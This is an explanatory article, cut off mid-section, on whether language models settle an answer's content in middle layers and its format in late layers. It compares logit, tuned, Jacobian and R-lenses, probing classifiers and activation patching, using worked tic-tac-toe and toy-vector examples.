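# Do language models settle a rough answer in intermediate layers and its format in late layers? Evidence from lens-style probes

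## The claim, and the parts of a language model it is about

A large language model is a neural network that takes some text and computes a probability for every piece of text that could come next. To generate text, a program picks one piece, appends it and runs the model again. Nearly all current models are transformers, which pass the text through a stack of layers, each with its own learned weights. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give 12 to 96 layers as typical, with more in some recent models.

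A common hypothesis is that the model settles the substance of its answer, at least roughly, in the early-to-middle layers of this stack, and that the last layers put the answer into the required words, symbols or layout. For example, if the question is which square to play in a board game, the model would settle on a square about halfway up the stack, and the remaining layers would turn that choice into the digit "9", the word "nine" or the phrase "bottom right".

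An older and stronger version of the claim, in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (2022), is that the last layers often barely change the model's internal state, so early layers determine the prediction and later ones mostly pass it along. More recent accounts give the late layers a larger role. *The Shape of Wisdom* (2026) summarises one in which early layers gather the input, middle layers build abstract features and late layers refine a prediction. Refining a prediction is not the same as formatting an answer, though the two are easy to confuse.

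### One prompt, from text to token

Take this prompt:

> Tic-tac-toe. Squares 1 to 9 run left to right, top to bottom. X holds 1 and 5. O holds 2 and 4. X to move. Best square:

Square 9 completes the diagonal 1-5-9 and wins the game. None of the other empty squares (3, 6, 7 and 8) wins immediately.

A program first cuts the text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words, and the model receives each token's integer ID instead of its letters. *Large Language Models Show Signs of Alignment with Human Neurocognition* (2025) gives the example of "guitar", which is cut into "guit" and "ar". The end of the prompt might become the three tokens "Best", " square" and ":". A table then converts each ID into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers.

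From here on the model keeps one vector at each token position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, treat this vector as a channel that all layers share, the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds its result back, so that at any point the vector is the sum of the original token vector and everything the layers have added so far. It has hundreds of entries in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. With $h_\ell$ for the vector at one position after layer $\ell$,

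$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + a_\ell + f_\ell$$

where $a_\ell$ comes from the layer's attention block and $f_\ell$ from its feed-forward block.

The attention block moves information between positions. At each position, it takes a weighted sum of vectors computed from that position and earlier ones, never later ones. The weights depend on how well each of those positions matches a query computed from the current one. Each block contains several attention heads, which do this in parallel with different learned parameters. The feed-forward block is a small two-layer network that works on each position separately, so only attention lets one token affect the vector at another position. The token vector for the colon in the prompt contains no information about the board, so any information about the diagonal at that position came through attention.

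Some of the early computation joins word fragments into representations of whole words. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, call this "detokenisation", and earlier research had placed it mostly in early-to-middle layers. The model also has to connect "X" with "1" and "5", and the numbers with places on a grid that isn't drawn in the prompt.

After the last layer, $L$, the model normalises the vector at the colon (rescales it to a standard range) and multiplies it by the unembedding, a matrix $W_U$ with one row for each token in the vocabulary. This gives every token a score. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

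$$p = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_L)\big)$$

If all has gone well, the token "9" gets the highest one. The colon is the answer position: the last position of the prompt, from which the model predicts the first token of the answer. (Some vocabularies have no single token for a space followed by a digit. The first token of the answer may then be a bare space, and an experimenter who wants to study the digit has to put that space into the prompt.)

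Models differ in their number of layers, so depth is easier to compare as a fraction of the stack, from 0 at the input to 1 at the output. For example, one model in the tic-tac-toe study *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (Nagar and Tan, 2026) has 28 layers, so its layer 14 is at depth 0.5 and its layer 25 is at about 0.89.

Jurafsky and Martin point out that the residual stream represents the current token in the lowest layers and usually the following token in the highest ones. At the answer position, the vector therefore starts out representing a colon and ends up representing a "9". The hypothesis is about the layers in between. The model could also work out part of the answer at an earlier position, such as the full stop after "X to move", and attention could then carry the result to the colon.

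### Content and surface form

The content of an answer is what it conveys, here the bottom-right square. Its surface form is the language, script, symbol, notation or layout in which it is written. "9", "nine", "neuf" and "bottom right" are four surface forms of the same content. Notation can also encode which player takes the square. Nagar and Tan encode X's moves as 1 to 9 and O's as 10 to 18, so each square has a different number for each player.

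A coarse answer gives part of the content. For example, "a corner square" narrows the choice to a group of squares without picking one. "A digit" narrows only the form of the answer, because it holds for every board and gives no information about where to play.

The word "format" can also blur the difference between an answer's surface form and the model's internal code for it. For the final matrix to give "9" a high score, the vector must point in the direction that this matrix associates with "9". A model could hold the token "9" at mid-depth in some other internal code and only later rotate it into that direction. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, propose three phases of roughly this sort. Layers first produce a set of candidates, then concentrate the probability on fewer of them, and finally convert the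 winner into a representation aligned with the unembedding. Although this resembles the hypothesis, the candidates are tokens, which already have a surface form. A late change of internal code is therefore compatible with the model having picked the digit, and not just the square, long before.

*The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark, 2024) proposes a scheme that comes closer to the claim. It has four stages: the model detokenises its input, builds features, converts those features into predictions of a concrete next token, and finally sharpens the predictions by removing what has become noise. The conversion begins about halfway through the layers. The scheme leaves open whether the features being converted already represent the answer or are only the material for it.

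### Four claims in one

The hypothesis bundles together at least four claims, and evidence for one of them often passes for evidence for the rest.

1. The content of the answer is present at the answer position by mid-depth.
2. A coarse answer comes before the exact one.
3. Late layers change the surface form and leave the content alone.
4. Later computation uses the content that was present at mid-depth.

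In claim 1, "present" must mean that some simple property of the vector separates boards where 9 is the best square from boards where 3 is, so that the best square can be read from the vector without working out the game. In a looser sense, the best square is present from the first layer, because the prompt contains the whole board and anyone who has the board can work out the answer. The fact that X holds 1 and 5 is a premise for working out the best square, which is the conclusion. The features that Lad and colleagues place in the first half of the model could be mostly premises. If so, their scheme would be right and claim 1 would still be false.

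Finding that "a corner" becomes readable before "square 9" is not enough to support claim 2. The total probability of all the corner squares can never be lower than the probability of square 9 alone, so "a corner" reaches any fixed threshold no later than "square 9", whatever the model is doing. Chance also favours the coarse answer, since a blind guess among the five empty squares hits a corner three times in five and square 9 once in five. Support for the claim would have to include a stretch of layers in which the corners as a group do much better than chance while the choice among the three free corners stays near one in three.

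Claim 3 could be false in two ways. The late layers may change the move, as when the mid-depth state favours square 6 but the model outputs 9. Or the digit may already be present with the square by mid-depth, leaving the late layers no formatting to do.

Establishing claim 4 requires an intervention, because information can sit in the residual stream without having any effect. Elhage and colleagues note that what a layer adds persists unless another layer actively deletes it, so a mid-depth state might contain the best square as a by-product while late layers compute the move afresh from the board. As Nagar and Tan put it, "Feature presence does not establish feature use". One possible intervention is activation patching, which replaces a state in one run of the model with the state from another run to see whether the output changes. Only reading the states, even with a lens (a probe that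 turns an intermediate state into scores over the vocabulary), can provide evidence about the first three claims but can't settle this one.

It is consistent to accept some of these four claims and reject others. For example, someone might accept that the square is present by mid-depth and drives the output, but deny that there was ever a coarse stage. The popular description, a rough answer first and formatting last, is true only if all four claims are true.

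### The rival accounts

On a rival account, the model settles the form of an answer before its content. According to *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025), early layers handle the easier parts of a prediction, such as function words ("the", "of") or the set of valid response options, while fact recall and reasoning take later layers. For the tic-tac-toe prompt, this would mean that the digits 1 to 9 rise together while other tokens fall, and only afterwards does "9" pull ahead of "3" and "6". This is easy to confuse with claim 2, because in both cases a group of digits rises before a single digit. The difference is which digits are in the group: all nine, including 1, 2, 4 and 5, if the model has fixed the form, but only 3, 6, 7, 8 and 9 if it has used the board.

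On another account, the model settles the answer and its format together, in late layers. At depth 0.5 the state would hold the board and the task but no chosen square, and the square and its digit would become readable within the same few layers near the top. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a similar arrangement in models that grade text, where the features indicating that the output should be a number and the features for the rating itself are both in the final feed-forward blocks. On this account, the middle layers still do necessary work, but they don't settle the answer.

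On the gradual refinement view, which Lad and colleagues discuss as iterative inference, each layer shifts the state in whatever direction lowers the prediction error, and nothing is settled at a particular place. The scores of the right square and the right kind of symbol would then both rise gradually over most of the layers. Researchers could still report an onset layer, the first layer at which some stated measure shows the answer to be readable, but its position would mostly reflect the threshold they chose.

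The remaining rival explanation is that the model computes the rough and exact parts in parallel. It draws on the transformer's additive structure. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) explains that the final scores are a sum of contributions from the model's components, and that the network behaves like many shallower networks side by side. Suppose one group of components adds 2 points to the squares towards the lower right (6, 8 and 9) and another adds 2 points to the free corners (3, 7 and 9). Square 9 ends with 4 points and the other four squares with 2 each, so the softmax gives square 9 about 65 percent of the probability among the five, although neither group alone favours it over the other squares in its set. The rough and exact parts would then have no fixed order, and damage to one group should leave the other's contribution intact.

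These accounts can mix, which makes them harder to refute cleanly. Lad and colleagues warn that the boundaries between their stages are fuzzy, that several stages can run at once, and that the stages describe aggregate behavior, which particular kinds of token may not follow. For example, a model may recall a fact about a city and compute the last digit of a sum in different ways.

### What a one-token answer hides

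The hypothesis is about how a single pass through the layers produces the next token, not how the model plans later ones. If the model is going to reply "The best square is 9", the next token after the colon is "The", and the 9 comes several passes later. The state at the colon might already hold the 9, since a model can build features for future tokens as well as for the next one. Finding it there would show that the model prepares later words, but not that late layers turn a square into a digit. If the model first writes out its reasoning, each written token becomes input to the first layer on the next pass. Late layers on one pass can therefore affect early layers on the next, so depth alone no longer gives the order of the computations.

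Prompts that force the answer into one token avoid both complications, and experimenters like them for that reason. They pay for it elsewhere. Write $c$ for the content, $s$ for the surface form the prompt asks for, and $t$ for the token that results:

$$t = g(c, s)$$

Claims 1 and 3 together mean that the model has $c$ by mid-depth and that the late layers apply $g$. But if every prompt in an experiment uses the same numbering, $s$ never varies, and the experiment can't separate $c$ from $t$, because the bottom-right square is always "9" and no other square is. If the score of "9" first rises at depth 0.8, the model may have computed the square at that point, or it may have computed the square at depth 0.5 and converted it into a digit at 0.8. If a probe separates the "9" boards from the "3" boards at depth 0.5, it may be detecting the square or the digit in some internal code. More prompts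 with the same numbering would not distinguish these possibilities.

It helps to vary $c$ and $s$ independently, so that the same square appears under different names and the same name stands for different squares. For example, if half of the prompts number the squares from the bottom right, the winning square is "1" in those prompts. A state that tracks the square will then group the prompts differently from a state that tracks the digit.

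## How lens-style probes read an intermediate layer, and how they can mislead

To find the onset layer, where "9" starts to score higher than "3", an experimenter needs token scores at every layer, but the model only computes them after the last one. A lens estimates the scores at an earlier layer by replacing all the remaining layers with something much simpler. The three common lenses use different replacements, and the choice of lens can greatly change the measured onset layer even though the model's computation stays the same.

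### The three lenses

The logit lens leaves the remaining layers out. It applies the model's own final normalisation and unembedding directly to the intermediate state:

$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_\ell)=\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell)\big)$$

The blog post *interpreting GPT* (nostalgebraist, 2020) introduced the logit lens using OpenAI's GPT-2, mainly a version with 1.6 billion parameters and 48 layers. The earliest layers often gave nonsense. Later layers gave shallow guesses (words of the right part of speech or register), then better guesses, which were often close to the final distribution well before the last layer. Some tokens skipped some of these phases. After "model with 175", the middle layers favoured "million", but the final prediction was a comma (the text continued with "billion"). In another prompt, GPT-2 correctly repeated the rare word "plasma", which stayed far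 down the ranking until the last few layers.

The early appearance of the part of speech fits the view that models settle form before content at least as well as it fits the view that they settle a rough answer first. The switch from "million" to a comma changed the content of the prediction, so it wasn't a formatting change.

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, replace the remaining layers with a matrix $A_\ell$ and a constant vector $b_\ell$, which they learn separately for each layer:

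$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell)=\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(A_\ell h_\ell+b_\ell)\big)$$

They freeze the model, start from the logit lens (the matrix changes nothing at first) and run ordinary text through both. If $p$ is the model's final distribution and $q_\ell$ the lens's distribution, training adjusts $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ to reduce the average KL divergence

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q_\ell)=\sum_v p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q_\ell(v)}$$

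where $v$ runs over the vocabulary. The divergence is zero when the two distributions match. Training takes 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each and needs no labels, because the target is the model's own output.

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, is more recent. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, developed it at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. It measures what a small change in the intermediate state does to the final one. If $h_{\ell,t}$ is the state after layer $\ell$ at position $t$, its effect on the final state at a position $t'$ is, to first order, a matrix of derivatives called the Jacobian. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ gives how far coordinate $i$ of the final state moves per unit of a tiny change in coordinate $j$ of the intermediate state. This matrix differs from prompt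 to prompt, so Gurnee and colleagues average it over source positions, over the same and all later target positions, and over 1,000 prompts that resemble pretraining text:

$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}_{t,\;t'\ge t,\;\mathrm{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

$$\mathrm{JLens}_\ell(h_\ell)=\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

*Anthropic's J-lens*, an engineer's account of the procedure, explains how to compute the matrix one row at a time. Each row takes one backward pass, the operation that computes gradients in training, starting from one coordinate of the final state. A model with 4,000 coordinates therefore needs 4,000 backward passes per prompt. Once the matrix is computed, reading a state takes a single matrix multiplication. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's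 reference code sums over the later positions instead of averaging, and skips the first 16 positions of each prompt because their statistics are unusual.

Because the J-lens averages over later positions, a high score for "9" means that states like this one tend to make the model more likely to write "9" now or some tokens later, whereas the logit and tuned lenses cover only the next token. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, conclude from a mathematical analysis that the J-lens mainly picks up predictions about nearby tokens.

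### A worked example

Suppose a state has two coordinates and the vocabulary has three tokens. The unembedding row is (1, 0) for "the", (0, 1) for "5" and (0, −1) for "4". Ignoring normalisation, a token's score is the dot product of its row with the state.

Let the state after some middle layer be (2, 0). The logit lens gives the scores 2, 0 and 0, so "the" gets

$$\frac{e^2}{e^2+e^0+e^0}\approx 0.79$$

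or 79 percent, and the two digits get about 11 percent each. An experimenter would probably write down that the model hasn't started on the answer yet.

Now let the later layers rotate the state by 90 degrees, to (0, 2). In the additive terms of the residual stream, they add (−2, 2). The scores become 0, 2 and −2, and "5" gets

$$\frac{e^2}{e^0+e^2+e^{-2}}\approx 0.87$$

or 87 percent. A lens that first transports the middle state through this rotation gives the same 87 percent, at the layer where the logit lens gave "the". The J-lens would do this exactly, because a rotation has the same Jacobian everywhere, and the tuned lens could learn it.

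The middle state did settle the digit. If it had been (−2, 0), the same rotation would have led to "4", so the sign of the first coordinate separates the two answers. But the transported reading doesn't establish whether that coordinate represents the number five or the symbol "5", because the lens prints its results in tokens and would print "5" in both cases. This is the same ambiguity as the one between the bottom-right square and the digit "9", and a better lens doesn't remove it.

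### Drift between layers

The logit lens assumes that a concept has the same direction in intermediate layers as in the final one. When it doesn't, the answer seems to appear late, and the experimenter may conclude that the late layers decided the answer when they only changed how it was represented. When introducing the lens, nostalgebraist pointed out that a model could rotate its vectors at every layer and still compute exactly the same function as GPT-2, which would make the lens useless. GPT-2 apparently doesn't do much of this, plausibly because each layer only adds to the vector, which makes it easy to keep the old directions.

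The logit lens works less well on other models. Belrose and colleagues found that the statistics of the hidden states differ more as more layers separate them, often with a sharp change at the final layer. In an example from GPT-Neo-2.7B, which has 32 layers, the logit lens gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21 (depth 0.66), while the tuned lens did. For BLOOM and OPT-125M, the logit lens's top token was often the input token in more than half of the layers.

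The J-lens corrects for drift only on average. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, an analysis from October 2026, work out which directions survive the averaging. For a direction $v$ of length 1, they show that

$$\|J_\ell v\|=a(v)\,\rho_\tau(v)\,\rho_c(v)$$

Here $a$ is the average size of the effect that a small change along $v$ has on the final layer. $\rho_\tau$ is the share of that effect that remains after averaging over later positions, and $\rho_c$ is the share that then remains after averaging over contexts. Both shares lie between 0 and 1. The lens therefore favours directions whose effect is large and consistent across tokens and texts.

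In the two-coordinate example, suppose the later layers rotate the state by 90 degrees one way in half of all texts and 90 degrees the other way in the rest. The state (2, 0) then fixes the answer in every text, as "5" in one half and "4" in the other. But the two rotations average to a matrix of zeros. So $a$ is 1, $\rho_c$ is 0, and the J-lens gives each of the three tokens a third of the probability.

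The J-lens could be similarly misleading in a board game. The numbering in the prompt determines whether the bottom-right square becomes "9" or "1", but the J-lens comes from ordinary text that contains no such numbering. It may show nothing at a layer where the model has already chosen the square, so a blank reading is weak evidence that the content is missing. It may also show a word that usually goes with that square, such as "corner".

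Researchers disagree about how to interpret the averaged matrix. Yan and colleagues treat it as roughly the best linear approximation of the later layers. Ostrow and colleagues object that this argument assumes the states follow a bell-shaped distribution, whereas transformer states have a few enormous values. They add that an average of Jacobians need not behave like any of the individual Jacobians, and they illustrate this with matrices from the middle layers of four open models.

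In Claude Sonnet 4.5, J-lens readings from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise. Either those layers contain nothing that the model could put into words, or the lens is too inaccurate there because errors build up as the backward pass goes through more layers. *R-lens* (Blank and colleagues, 2026) tested the second possibility with a variant that changes the backward pass but not the model's actual computation. It treats the divisor in each normalisation as a constant, simplifies the derivative of the activation function, and splits the credit evenly between the two branches of each gated feed-forward block.

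For the prompt "The capital of the country where sushi originated is", the R-lens found "Japan" on the token "sushi" at layer 2, while the J-lens found it only at layer 14. For "The athlete Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the R-lens found "basketball" on "Jordan" at layer 4 and the J-lens at layer 20. These prompts are hand-picked, but the R-lens also did better on average in every model except the smallest of each architecture. According to *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026), the R-lens can change which directions stand out, especially in early layers, but it uses the same states and vocabulary as the J-lens. The choice of lens alone can therefore shift the layer where an answer first appears by 12 or 16 layers.

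Blank and colleagues also tested whether the new directions affect the model's answers. On 30 two-step questions, they removed the direction for the intermediate word (such as "Japan") from the states and sampled eight answers before and after. In nearly all models, removing the R-lens direction lowered accuracy much more than removing the J-lens or logit-lens direction. The early readings are therefore probably not just noise. However, "Japan" at the token "sushi" is an intermediate step toward the answer "Tokyo", so its early appearance is not evidence that the model settles on "Tokyo" early.

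### Skipping ahead to the final answer

The tuned lens can err in the opposite direction and make the answer seem to arrive too early. It is trained to match the model's final output, even at layers where the model hasn't yet computed that output. Suppose the prompt is "The color of the planet fourth from the Sun is", and a middle layer represents Mars but not its colour, which later layers look up. If states that represent Mars often come before the word "red" in the training text, the tuned lens can learn to turn the Mars direction into a high score for "red". It would then show "red" at a layer that represents only Mars.

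Gurnee and colleagues found that the tuned lens tends to skip ahead in this way on prompts with unspoken intermediate steps, and they consider it less useful than even the logit lens for reading those steps. Belrose and colleagues designed the training so that it doesn't reward the lens for learning more than the model has learned. This is an advantage over a probe that learns from correct answers, but the limit is what the whole model has learned, so the lens can still give an answer that the layer being read hasn't reached.

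*A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which an outside researcher wrote at Anthropic's request, explains why the J-lens should be less prone to this problem. The tuned lens in effect gives the best guess about the end of the computation, given everything that usually accompanies the current state. The J-lens uses a Jacobian, which describes the effect of an infinitesimal change, too small to trigger the further processing that a full-strength representation of Mars would. I would still expect some leakage, because if later layers turn Mars into "red" in a nearly linear way in most texts, the averaged Jacobian includes that conversion.

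Attempts to improve the J-lens can bring the problem back. Petrowitsch and colleagues describe a J++-lens, which sorts states into eight clusters, computes an average Jacobian for each and combines the Jacobians with learned weights. They train the weights on tasks with a known intermediate step so that the lens shows that step. For example, the lens should show "heart" when the question is how many chambers the organ that pumps blood has. This is reasonable for detecting hidden concepts but risky for measuring when a concept first appears, because the training has already favored weights that make the concept show up.

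### A failed replication on GPT-2

One independent replication in 2026 found that the J-lens did worse than the logit lens on GPT-2. The experimenter, a self-described beginner, wrote a new implementation and checked that it reduced exactly to the logit lens when $J_\ell$ was the identity matrix. They fitted the lens first on 30 text sequences and then on 150, while the original used 1,000 prompts.

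The main test measured how highly each lens ranked the model's final top token on 60 new prompts. In GPT-2 small (124 million parameters), the logit lens ranked it higher at all 11 layers tested. Its median rank for the token stayed between 1 and 43, while the J-lens's was in the thousands in the early layers and between about 5 and 38 in the last two. In GPT-2 medium (355 million), the logit lens did better at 22 of 23 layers and nearly tied at the other. Using 150 sequences instead of 30 hardly changed the outcome. Skipping the first 32 positions of each sequence improved the J-lens's average rank in the early layers from 8,320 to 408, still far worse than the logit lens's.

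The main test favours the logit lens because the J-lens isn't designed to recover the next token. The J-lens also did worse in a second test, which scored the tokens one to five positions further on. That result is harder to dismiss, because the J-lens should have an advantage on those tokens. In the small model, the gap at layer 9 of 12 was 8 to 9 nats, a factor of several thousand in probability.

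GPT-2 may be a poor model for testing whether a new lens improves on the logit lens. Belrose and colleagues noted that the logit lens works reasonably well there, and a lens that corrects for drift can't help much where there is little drift. *The Jacobian lens*, an online tutorial and so not strong evidence either, reports the opposite result for a model of 0.8 billion parameters, where the J-lens did better on all six test suites. In a French prompt about the season after summer, the J-lens ranked "season" and "summer" near the top at middle layers where the logit lens ranked them at 999 or worse.

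Even on larger models, the J-lens may have only a modest advantage over the logit lens in an experiment on a one-token answer. According to the outside review, a J-lens restricted to a single target position only mildly outperforms the logit lens in Anthropic's own comparisons, and most of the gain comes from including later tokens. A one-token answer has no later tokens of interest. With a small open model, it would be unwise to report an onset from the J-lens without also reporting the logit lens result.

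### Frequent tokens and concepts of several tokens

A lens can favour certain tokens whatever the prompt is. Belrose and colleagues measured this bias in GPT-Neo-2.7B by averaging the logit lens's distribution over many texts and comparing it with the average of the model's real output. For most layers the divergence was 4 to 5 bits. On the same measure, the outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B differed by 0.0068 bits. The tuned lens had much less of this bias.

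The GPT-2 replication shows how much a bias towards common tokens can improve a lens's apparent accuracy. Each token has its own constant, which both lenses add to its score, and these constants correlated at 0.66 with the logarithm of the token's frequency. When the experimenter subtracted them, the logit lens's median rank for the final token at the first layer worsened from 43 to 910. In another test, keeping only the largest 1 percent of the entries in $J_\ell$ made the J-lens win at 7 of 11 layers. But across all 60 prompts its top token was always one of the same nine, all generic filler such as commas and spaces.

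This kind of bias would make common answers appear too early and rare answers too late. It could also make function words falsely appear to come before content words. In tic-tac-toe, a lens that is always biased toward "1" over "9" would make the boards where square 1 wins look settled sooner. The remedy is to compare the same token's scores across boards at the same layer, for example by measuring how much higher "9" scores when 9 is the best square than when it isn't.

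All three lenses score single tokens, so concepts that take several tokens are harder to read. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "photoperiodism". If the lens shows only "photo", we can't tell whether the state represents photoperiodism, photography or something else. A number such as 22 has the same problem in a model that splits numbers into digits.

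This can produce a false positive for the hypothesis about coarse answers. Suppose the model has settled on the bottom-right square and will write "bottom right". The lens may show "bottom" in a middle layer. This looks like a coarse answer, as if the model had chosen the row but not the column, but it could equally be the first token of an exact answer.

### Probes that bypass the vocabulary

A probing classifier avoids tokens altogether. The experimenter collects states from many prompts, labels each with the property of interest and trains a small model to predict the label from the state. In the simplest version, a linear probe, the prediction is

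$$\hat{y}=\mathrm{softmax}(W h_\ell+b)$$

with $W$ and $b$ learned from the labelled examples. The label can be "bottom-right square" even when the prompts call that square "9", "1" or "bottom right", so the probe can look for content that has no token of its own. A still simpler method averages the states for each answer and assigns a new state to the nearest average.

Linear probes also give a rough check on a lens. Blank and colleagues trained probes to distinguish ten concepts of the same kind, such as ten athletes, and recorded the earliest layer where the probes reached 99 percent accuracy. The R-lens came closer to that layer than the J-lens did. For landmarks, the R-lens succeeded at an earlier layer than the probes, so the probe result is not a strict limit on how early a lens can work.

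A probe may compute the answer itself instead of reading it from the model's state. At the colon, the state may well contain the whole board, and a large enough probe could learn to find the best square from that. The results would then show an early onset for a move that the model hasn't computed. Barez and colleagues recommend using the simplest probe that works, together with a control task in which each input gets a random label. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones. If a probe gets 80 percent on the best squares but 75 percent on random labels, its accuracy mostly reflects its capacity to memorise.

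Another method, Patchscopes, uses the language model itself to describe the state. It copies the state into a different prompt, such as "cat → cat; 135 → 135; hello → hello; ?", at the position of the question mark, and takes the model's next token as the description. This can express more than a linear map can. But Barez and colleagues warn that the state may be unlike anything the model normally has at that position. The layers after the copy also continue to compute, so a correct description may include work that the original layer hadn't done.

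### Activation patching

To test whether the model uses what a probe finds, an experimenter can delete it. Amnesic probing takes the direction $w$ that a probe has learned and removes that component from the state:

$$\tilde{h}=h-\frac{h^\top w}{\|w\|^2}\,w$$

If the model then plays worse, something along $w$ mattered to its play. If it plays as well as before, the information may have been redundant, so we can't conclude that the model didn't use it.

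Activation patching replaces the state instead. Take two tic-tac-toe prompts with the same numbering and wording. On board A, X holds 1 and 5, O holds 2 and 4, and the winning square is 9. On board B, X holds 1 and 2, O holds 4 and 5, and the winning square is 3. The experiment has three steps:

1. Run the model on board A and save the state at the colon after layer $\ell$.
2. Run it on board B, and after layer $\ell$ overwrite the state at the colon with the saved one.
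3. Let the remaining layers run, and see how far the output has moved from "3" towards "9".

With $m$ for the score of "9" minus the score of "3", a common way to express the result is

$$\frac{m_{\mathrm{patched}}-m_B}{m_A-m_B}$$

which is 0 if the patch does nothing and 1 if it reproduces the preference from board A.

Any large disturbance may change the output, so the patch needs controls. One control copies the state from a different board where 3 is also the winning square, which should leave the answer at "3". Another adds a random change of the same size as the patch. A third copies the state at a different position, which tests whether the effect is specific to the colon.

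A full patch also carries over everything else in the state, so Gurnee and colleagues used a narrower one that swaps the amounts of two J-lens directions and leaves the rest unchanged. If a state contains 3 units of the "Soccer" direction and 1 of "Rugby", the swap makes it 1 and 3. To test whether these directions were special, they split each concept's vector into a part made of a few J-lens directions and a remainder, and rescaled both to the same size. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, swaps along the first part put the new word among the top five outputs in 59 percent of trials. Swaps along the remainder did so in 5 percent, although the remainder held about 93 percent of the vector's variance. When they then held the relevant J-lens coordinates at their original values in all layers, the 5 percent fell to zero, so even this small effect had evidently passed through the J-lens directions.

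The layer matters as much as the controls. The model computes its output at the colon from the final state $h_L$ there and nothing else, so overwriting $h_L$ with the state from board A must reproduce board A's output exactly, in any transformer and on any task. Slightly earlier it is nearly as automatic. For a patch after layer $\ell$, the final state is the patched one plus whatever the remaining layers add:

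$$h_L=h_\ell^{A}+\sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L}(a_k+f_k)$$

When few layers remain after a patch, they usually add too little to undo it, so a changed output shows only that the patched-in state was already about to produce that output. In the two-coordinate example, suppose a late patch puts (0, 2), which leads to "5", into a run heading for "4". Even if the last layer shifts the state towards "4" by adding (0, −0.5), the state ends at (0, 1.5) and "5" still gets 79 percent of the probability.

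Before the first layer, the patch can't have any effect, because both prompts end in the same colon and the two states at that position are identical. The effect must therefore rise from 0 to 1 somewhere between the input and the output whether or not the hypothesis is true, so only the depth at which it rises is informative.

Even a patch that works at depth 0.5 doesn't show what kind of information the state carried. It may have carried the chosen square, the digit "9", or only the premise that X holds 1 and 5, from which later layers computed the move. Patching between boards with different numberings can distinguish the first two. If board B numbers its squares from the bottom right, the model should output "1" if the patched state carries the bottom-right square and "9" if it carries the digit.

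## Ordinary text and factual questions: when the answer appears

Most experiments on intermediate layers use ordinary text, where the right answer is the next word and has no prescribed numbering or layout. These experiments can trace how a prediction develops across layers, but they rarely separate its content from its format.

### Stages of inference

Lad and colleagues propose four stages: joining word fragments, building features, predicting tokens and sharpening the prediction. For part of their evidence, they took four GPT-2 and four Pythia models and either deleted one layer, which leaves $a_\ell+f_\ell$ out of the residual stream, or swapped two neighbouring layers. Without retraining, the models kept 72 to 95 percent of their original accuracy at predicting the next token.

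Deleting or swapping layers did the most damage at the start and end of the network. Deleting the first layer made every model spread its probability thinly over many tokens. Swapping the last two layers did the same to some models, though not to GPT-2. In the middle, swapping layers did less harm than deleting them, so the exact order of those layers seems to matter less than having them.

The middle layers may still settle some answers. These figures are averages over ordinary text, where many tokens are easy to predict, so a layer could look dispensable even if it is essential for recalling a fact. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) point out in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* that models in studies of this kind tolerate missing layers on most tasks, with mathematics the notable exception.

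The evidence for the last two stages comes from individual neurons in the feed-forward blocks. Each neuron adds a fixed vector $w$ to the residual stream, scaled by how active it is, and $W_U w$ gives its direct effect on the score of every token. Lad and colleagues call it a prediction neuron if it sharply raises the scores of a few tokens and barely changes the rest, and a suppression neuron if it sharply lowers the scores of a few. Prediction neurons begin to appear around depth 0.5, where the logit lens's output also starts to approach the model's final output. They are most common at about 0.85, and suppression neurons outnumber them in the last few layers.

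Lad and colleagues call the final stage residual sharpening. It could include formatting, but they can't tell from their measurements. Suppose that at depth 0.9 the tokens "9", "nine" and "3" each have a score of 3 and a third of the probability. Suppression neurons could then settle the form of the answer by lowering "nine" to 0, or its content by lowering "3" to 0. Either way, the two remaining tokens end up with 49 percent each, so the entropy (a measure of how evenly the probability is spread) falls by the same amount. In some Pythia models, the entropy even rises in the last layers, which means that the model becomes less confident without necessarily changing its answer.

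In one experiment on form, they trained linear probes on the activity of 32 prediction and suppression neurons to predict whether the next token would end in "-ing". Groups of neurons did better than any single one, and groups of prediction neurons were sometimes more accurate than the model itself. These neurons carry information about a word's ending, but they ran no matching test of content, such as whether the verb would be "running" or "eating", so the result can't show that the neurons specialize in form.

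A revised scheme has three stages. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, propose mixing up to depth 0.2, compression from 0.2 to 0.85 and refinement after that. "Compression" sounds as if the model were boiling its state down to a rough answer, but the measure behind the word is about something else. It stacks the states at all positions of the prompt into one matrix with singular values $\sigma_1\ge\sigma_2\ge\dots$ and computes

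$$H=-\sum_j p_j\log p_j,\qquad p_j=\frac{\sigma_j^2}{\sum_k\sigma_k^2}$$

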